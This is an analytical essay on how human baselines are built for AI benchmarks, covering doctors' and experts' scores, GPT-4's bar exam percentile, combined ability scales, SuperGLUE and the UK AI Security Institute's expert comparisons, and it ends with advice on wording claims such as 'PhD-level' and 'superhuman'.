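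The doctors in Microsoft's study spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case on cases difficult enough for a medical journal to publish. The researchers had asked them to complete as many as possible during the study period, which may have encouraged them to hurry. Doctors who ordered more expensive tests tended to be more accurate. But lack of effort can't fully explain the doctors' scores, because the older model GPT-4o spent slightly less on tests and still got 49.3% of cases right.

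Attention checks catch only the participants who make the least effort. In *HumanVQA*'s follow-up experiment, the researchers removed the results of one participant who typically answered within a tenth of a second. Someone who reads every question but gives up after their first idea would pass these checks. Paying for correct answers may help, though METR's bonuses for speed and success led some contractors to abandon difficult tasks.

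### Baseliners who use AI

A participant who wants to finish quickly can now ask a model for the answer. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of crowd-workers on a summarizing task had used a language model. Models have become much better and more widely used since then, so the temptation to use them has probably grown.

Secret use of AI moves the human score towards the model's:

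measured score = (1 − *h*) × *p* + *h* × *m*

If a share *h* of the answers come from a model, the measured score is (1 − *h*)*p* + *hm*, where *p* is people's own accuracy and *m* is the model's. For example, if people would get 40% right by themselves and a fifth of the answers come from a model that is right 90% of the time, the measured score is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50%. The model's answers make people look better and the model's lead look smaller. People also seem to make the same mistakes as models, because some of the mistakes are the model's.

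When people work at home, only their honesty ensures that they follow an instruction not to use AI. Supervised testing is more reliable, but it costs more and makes it harder to recruit specialists who live far apart. Long tasks are especially hard to supervise, and the experts in *TasteVal* worked a median of 67 hours per attempt.

Even honest participants may no longer be used to working without AI. Wu and colleagues report that 66% of American doctors use language models, so many would have to work differently in a test that forbids them. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs that unaided skill can decline. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found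 at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

The study compared different patients before and after, so something other than reliance on AI may have contributed to the decline. If the effect is real, an unaided baseline measured today could be lower than one measured a few years ago, even for doctors with the same training and experience. A model could then outperform unaided doctors partly because the doctors had got worse.

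Some professionals refuse to work without AI. METR encountered this in 2026 while studying whether AI makes programmers faster, which required them to do some of their tasks without it. Some programmers declined to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Those who agree to a test without AI may rely on it less and have kept more of their skills, in which case their scores would overstate what the profession can do unaided. They may also be people who never learned to use AI well, and it is hard to say whether they are better or worse than their colleagues when neither group uses it.

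## When a claim that a model has passed the experts holds

The same human score can support one conclusion about a model and be too low to support another. Suppose a physicist takes a test on everything in a physics degree. She gets 55% without preparing, and would get 75% after two weeks of review. A model gets 70%. If we want to know who answers more of these questions today, what the physicist has forgotten should count, so we use her 55% and the model does better. If we want to know whether the model has passed what she could do with preparation, we use 75%, and the model is still behind.

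Readers who expect someone with a PhD to know the whole syllabus make the opposite mistake. They compare the model with an imagined physicist who has forgotten nothing and would score perhaps 95%. The model then seems 25 points short of "PhD level", although it is 15 points ahead of the real physicist.

### Which way each effect pushes

The other effects on human scores also have to be judged against a particular claim. In the table, "favours the model" means the comparison makes the model look better than it should.

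| Effect | Human score | Claim that the model outscored these people | Claim that the model exceeds what experts can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts have forgotten material | Lower | No bias | Favours the model |
| Questions fall outside their specialties | Lower | No bias | Favours the model |
| People have no references or time to prepare | Lower | No bias if the claim states the conditions | Favours the model |
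| Evaluators use the best attempt or count any correct answer | Higher | Favours people | Favours people, unless the claim is about a team |
| Evaluators keep questions that the same experts got right | Higher | Favours people | Favours people |
| Evaluators keep questions that earlier models got wrong | Little change, but lowers models' scores | Favours people | Favours people |

A model's lead is most convincing when the known biases in the comparison favour people. In *TasteVal*, the experts had just studied the field, and the best human attempt at each task set the baseline. Forgetting or an unlucky choice of expert therefore can't easily explain why the leading model won. Microsoft's comparison with doctors is much weaker evidence about experts, because generalists worked on specialists' cases without reference materials.

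The size of a bias matters as much as its direction. Experts scored 70% or 81% on GPQA Diamond, depending on who recruited them, but a model that scores 96% is ahead of both groups. But in *HumanVQA*, whether seven models beat people depended on how the people saw the pictures.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Many US states use this exam to license lawyers. The claim soon appeared in newspapers and law journals. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out where the percentile came from.

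OpenAI's technical report gave no source for its claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. The researchers who ran the simulated exam said in a footnote that they used a chart from a recent sitting. The exam's makers don't publish percentiles, and the best-known unofficial charts come from Illinois, which used to run a similar exam. One of these charts, for February 2019, puts a score of 300 out of 400 at the 90th percentile, and GPT-4 scored 298.

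Many people who fail the bar exam in July retake it in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters, who score much lower than first-time takers. GPT-4's score is only at the 68th percentile on the July chart.

About 23% of July candidates nationally are repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's rank among first-timers. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. Their average is 287.6, and he worked out the spread from the share who fail:

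*σ* = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

Here *x* is the pass mark, *μ* is the average, and *z* is the point on a standard bell curve that has the failing share below it. In Martínez's results, for example, 31% of first-timers score below 270, which corresponds to *z* = −0.50, so *σ* is −17.6/−0.50, or about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above average, ahead of about 62% of first-timers.

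We can use the same numbers to work out GPT-4's rank among people who pass. Of every 100 first-timers, 31 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62 score below GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. The article's abstract gives 48%, the figure its table lists for a score of 300.

| Score out of 400 | Percentile, February | Percentile, July | Percentile, first-timers | Percentile, first-timers who passed |
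|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 58 | 37 | 31 | 0 |
| 298 (GPT-4) | about 90 | 68 | 62 | 45 |
| 320 | 98 | 90 | 82 | 74 |
| 350 | 99+ | 99+ | 96 | 94 |

GPT-4's percentile changes by 45 points from the first group to the last, while the percentile for a score of 350 changes by only about five. GPT-3.5, the previous model, was at the 2nd percentile or lower in every group. The choice of comparison group matters most when a model scores in the middle of the human range, as GPT-4 did in 2023.

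Models now score above that range on many tests. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, and the leading models now score about 96%. If they have improved nearly as much in law, they would rank close to the top of any of these groups, and the dispute about GPT-4 is now useful mainly for showing how to read percentiles.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who made the original estimate reject the new one. Martínez defends his choice of groups in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. He thinks the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates or, if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with "an actual lawyer", with those who pass.

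His argument against the February chart is convincing, and the 90% was too high for candidates in general. But people who have just passed the exam aren't typical lawyers either, because they have usually spent months revising for it. If lawyers forget as doctors do, those who have practised for ten years would do considerably worse without preparation, and GPT-4 would probably have ranked above the 45th percentile among them.

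### From the exam to the job

These percentiles don't show how well GPT-4 could have worked as a lawyer. As Martínez points out, the Uniform Bar Exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and answering multiple-choice questions is unlike lawyers' daily work. The essays, which make up half of the exam, are closer to it. Among people who pass, GPT-4 ranked at the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice half and at the 15th on the essays. Martínez got almost the same multiple-choice result when he repeated the test (75.6% correct, compared with 75.7% originally), but he has doubts about the essay score because the graders did not follow the official procedure.

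Research on forgetting is another reason for caution. People remember what they use, so the questions practitioners miss are mostly about things they don't need to know. MIT seniors had forgotten the most mechanics if their major didn't require it, and an experienced doctor can recognize an overactive thyroid without recalling the biochemistry. A lawyer who drafts wills can forget the rules on when the police may search a car. If a model beats her by 30 points on a broad exam, mostly because of questions like that, its lead matters little to her clients.

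Professional exams are broad because nobody knows in advance what a client will bring. A man who wants a will may mention that he is separated from his wife and owns a house in Portugal. His lawyer doesn't need to know Portuguese law, but she has to notice that it matters. A model that retains a little about everything may flag more of these issues than she does, at any hour and for very little money. How much this is worth depends on how often such issues come up, which an exam doesn't measure.

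Measuring how well models do a job requires testing them on that job, or something close to it. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six leading models on 413 complex questions about decisions that European executives face, and concluded that the models fell short of expert judgment. Experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating the models. They judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 62% of the points on the checklists for a good answer, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 met 58%. Both companies have since released stronger models.

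However, a checklist is a demanding standard, because it can compare the model with an imagined expert who forgets nothing. A real executive who answered the same questions in the same time might also leave out a third of the points, so a score of 62% alone doesn't show that the model is worse than real executives.

The best model also beat *TasteVal*'s experts at choosing experiments, so the models' lead extends beyond recall. Broad exams are poor evidence that a model can do a professional's work, but it may still be able to.

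### People and models on one scale

Exam comparisons cover one test at a time. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to combine many of them, using a method called the Rosetta Stone that researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed to rank models. Scales of this kind usually assume that a score depends on the difference between a test-taker's ability *C* and a test's difficulty *D*:

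score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

The constant *a* determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A test-taker whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it. Different models take overlapping sets of tests, so a computer can search for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores at once. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. The Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

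| Group | Estimated ability | When models passed it | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 | MMLU 34.5%, ScienceQA 88.4%, TriviaQA 79.7% |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 | GPQA Diamond 21.9%, GSM8K 96.8%, MATH 40%, OSWorld 72.4% |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 | GPQA Diamond 81.2% and 69.7%, MMLU 89.8% |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet passed in the data | FrontierMath 35%, PRBench Finance 79.6% |
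| Top performer | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 | GeoBench 90%, MATH 90% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, has the same estimated ability as the domain experts. The strongest model in the data is OpenAI's GPT-5, at 2.81. It is now more than a year old, and newer models have probably passed the committee as well.

As the last column shows, each group has only two to four human scores. Two of the three for domain experts come from the same 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and the third is MMLU's estimate, which no expert ever achieved. The claim that models passed domain experts in 2025 therefore largely means that they passed them on GPQA Diamond.

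The top performers are a champion at GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, and the olympiad medallist from the MATH study. The Policy Lab entered the medallist's score under MATH's hardest level, although his 20 problems came from all levels. The confidence interval for his success rate is 70% to 97%. If *a* were 1, that range would correspond to a difference of 2.6 in estimated ability, more than the gap between average people and domain experts. The Policy Lab's forecast has a 95% interval of only ten months, from May 2027 to March 2028, which seems far too narrow given how uncertain the target is.

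The Policy Lab's main analysis covers 30 of the 38 benchmarks. The other eight are mostly tests of common sense, and when they are included, average people rank above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

On SimpleBench, a set of common-sense questions that were hard for models, nine ordinary people averaged 83.7%. With *a* = 1, the formula puts their ability 1.6 above the test's difficulty. The experts' two scores on GPQA Diamond put them only 0.8 to 1.5 above that test's difficulty. The method estimates difficulty largely from models' scores, so it can rate a test that people find easy as harder than graduate-level science.

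The Policy Lab blames missing data, since nobody gave average people the hardest science tests. When it filled such gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average humans, but the average humans still ranked higher than they should. A single scale probably can't fit both people and models. Someone who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can almost always answer a common-sense question about time or space, but models often solve the chemistry problem and get the common-sense question wrong.

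Leaving out the common-sense tests is reasonable if the conclusion covers only technical questions with definite answers. A commenter on the analysis objected that models can't have passed experts in every sense, because experts still have jobs. The Policy Lab agrees that reaching the "domain expert" level on its scale doesn't mean a model can replace an expert.

### "Superhuman" at understanding language

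Claims that models had passed ordinary readers had similar problems before anyone tested PhDs. By 2023 the best systems scored above the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, and humans ranked eighth on its leaderboard. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* examined how evaluators had produced the human scores.

On almost every task, people answered a small sample of the questions and the systems answered all of them. The smallest sample was 3% of the test. Most of the human scores were majority votes, but one was an average of individual scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and the lowest pay was on a task where the systems had a large lead.

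Some of the questions were also unfair to people. One asked which factors change the motion of a moving object, and the answer key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A person can't work that out by reasoning, but a system trained on thousands of similar questions may learn the habits of the people who wrote the key.

Systems could also do well by remembering their training data. On another test, one system's accuracy dropped from 76% to below 2% when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in that data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) raises the same problem for newer claims, including that a model "outperforms most humans on the bar exam". Many benchmarks have been online for years with their answers, so a model may have seen them in training.

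Most of these faults lowered the human scores or raised the systems' scores, though majority voting often raises the human scores. The 2023 critique recommended that evaluators pay people properly, train them, and publish each person's answers. With those answers, anyone could calculate the average, majority-vote and best individual scores, and check whether a claim holds against all three.

The word "superhuman" is still used loosely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it, in quotation marks, to models that exceed average human accuracy on a benchmark, a standard that about half of the people who take a typical test also meet.

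### The UK's comparison with PhD-level experts

Governments use human baselines to judge whether a model is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models know enough chemistry and biology to help someone cause serious harm. AISI (2024) compared five unnamed models with human experts on more than 600 questions and found that several did about as well as "PhD-level experts".

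The design avoids many of the usual problems. The questions were private, so the models couldn't have memorized them, and the models and the experts wrote answers in their own words, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience and were familiar with the format. Because they could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question, forgetting should have affected the result much less than in a closed-book exam.

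The weak point was the small number of experts. Two answered the basic biology questions, and three answered each of the advanced chemistry and laboratory automation sets. Eleven answered advanced biology questions, but each answered only some of them. If experts' scores typically differ from their average by 10 points, the average of three experts has a standard error of 10/√3, or about 6 points, not counting uncertainty from the choice of questions. The result could therefore have been "on a par" even if the model or the experts had a moderate lead.

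An AI grader marked the answers. It almost never accepted an answer that human graders had marked wrong, but it often disagreed with them about partial credit. Its agreement with human graders was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.8 among the human graders themselves.

By December 2025, models were well ahead of the experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports expert scores of 38% on its biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, with more than 280 questions in each set. The best models beat the expert baseline by up to 60% in relative terms, which in biology would mean a score of about 61%, or 23 points more than the experts. Even if only three people had set the baseline, a lead that large would be hard to explain by chance.

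On questions about troubleshooting experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts for the first time on problems that include laboratory images.

It is less clear whom these experts represent. AISI counted "equivalent professionals" as experts alongside people with PhDs, and gave four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example. Someone with that background may never have worked in a laboratory, but some of the questions are about laboratory techniques.

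Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* how AISI chooses its baseliners. They first agree with the people who will use the results on which humans a model would have to beat to cause concern. Experts with plenty of time and web access might serve as an "upper bound of human capabilities", while hurried novices are closer to a typical user without AI. Calling the expert baseline an upper bound is too generous. Experts who get 38% working from a general background in biology are unlikely to be near the limit of what people can do, since a specialist in the technique or a team of colleagues would probably do better.

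Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also found that when they offered a bonus for each correct answer, some people wrote a short wrong answer to a hard question and moved on to the next. Before starting a large experiment, AISI now asks colleagues to look for ways to earn the money without doing the work.

For AISI's purpose, an ordinary forgetful expert is a reasonable standard, because the worry is that a model could give a novice help that would otherwise have to come from a trained person, and trained people forget things. But the novice needs more than correct answers. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models have "far surpassed PhD-level expertise", then adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*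 presented the findings to the public as "hard numbers". Those numbers are good evidence that models outscore ordinary experts on difficult written questions, which is a narrower claim than having far surpassed PhD-level expertise.

Safety measures also complicate comparisons in this field, because a model may refuse to answer. While testing an unreleased model, SecureBio found that two other models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some sets but did better on those they answered. Counting refusals as errors measures what an ordinary user would get, while leaving them out measures what the model knows. Human experts often answer only a subset of the questions, so a fair comparison has to score the model on the same subset.

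### Testing people and AI together

AISI has also tested more directly whether models help novices, by asking people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

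In 2026 a group of AI researchers argued for far wider use of this kind of test. Benchmarks influence what companies build, and a benchmark that a model can win just by beating people rewards replacing them. The model gets no credit for asking a useful question, explaining an answer so that someone can check it, or helping the user get better at her job. A more accurate model can make a team perform worse if people can't predict when it will fail.

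The group proposes starting with real software problems and four conditions. Some participants would work alone, some would work with an AI system in real time, and some would hand work to the system and review it later. In the fourth condition, the system would work alone. Researchers would measure the number of problems solved in each condition and the time taken, and check whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones. They would also test participants without AI before and afterwards to see whether their own skills had changed.

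The obvious objections to such studies are that they are slow and expensive, and that their results depend on how well participants use AI. A more serious objection is that the person may contribute nothing. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little experience of biology a range of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, they outscored the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI or colleagues.

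But the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Wu and colleagues found the same with doctors. The models in Zhang's study date from 2025, and people may add even less to better ones.

A person working with a model outscores the model alone only if she knows when to overrule it. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a novice overrules it on 20. If the model was right on 12 of those and she is right on 8, the team scores 76. If she can tell where the model is weak, she might instead overrule it on 20 questions where it was right on 5 and she is right on 10, and the team scores 85. She improves the score if she is right more often than the model on the questions where she overrules it, even if she is less accurate overall.

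The objection is a strong argument against replacing the model's own score with a team's. A low team score could mean a weak model or an unskilled user, so an evaluator who measured only the team might badly underestimate what the model can do. Zhang and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that people were not getting the best out of the models, which training might fix. Where the law or common sense requires a person to make the final decision, the team's score is still the one that matters to patients and clients. Evaluators can show whether the person helps by reporting scores for people alone, the model alone and both together.

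### Wording that fits the evidence

Most overstated claims would be accurate with a few more words. The examples below use results from several kinds of comparison.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals answered the questions under stated conditions | The system diagnosed more of these cases than 21 generalist doctors working without references | The system is better than doctors |
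| Specialists answered questions matched to their fields | The model outscored 94% of the virologists on questions chosen for them | The model is a better virologist |
| Rank among exam candidates | GPT-4 scored higher than an estimated 62% of first-time candidates | GPT-4 is better than most lawyers |
| A pooled human score | The model solved fewer problems than eight teams did between them | The model is below human level |
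| An estimate, with no experts tested | The model scored above an estimate based on top exam candidates | The model beat human experts |
| An answer key by specialists, with no one else tested | The model got 49 of 50 research problems right | The model beat the specialists |
| Graders compared finished work without knowing who did it | The model's work won or tied in 48% of comparisons | The model can do 48% of the job |
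| People worked with and without the model | Novices did better with the model than with the internet alone | The model turns novices into experts |

"PhD-level" is hard to use accurately because people with PhDs have scored anywhere from 9% to 81% on tests where evaluators used them as experts. A claim can instead give the number of people tested, their field and their score, which takes little more space and can be checked. "Expert-level" has the same problem unless the experts answered questions from their own field.

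"Superhuman" should mean that a model does better than any person can, including the best specialists with time to prepare and their usual tools. Chess programs meet that standard. A model that outscores every physicist on a test of all of physics may be superhuman in its breadth of knowledge, but it would have to beat the people who work on optics to be superhuman in optics.
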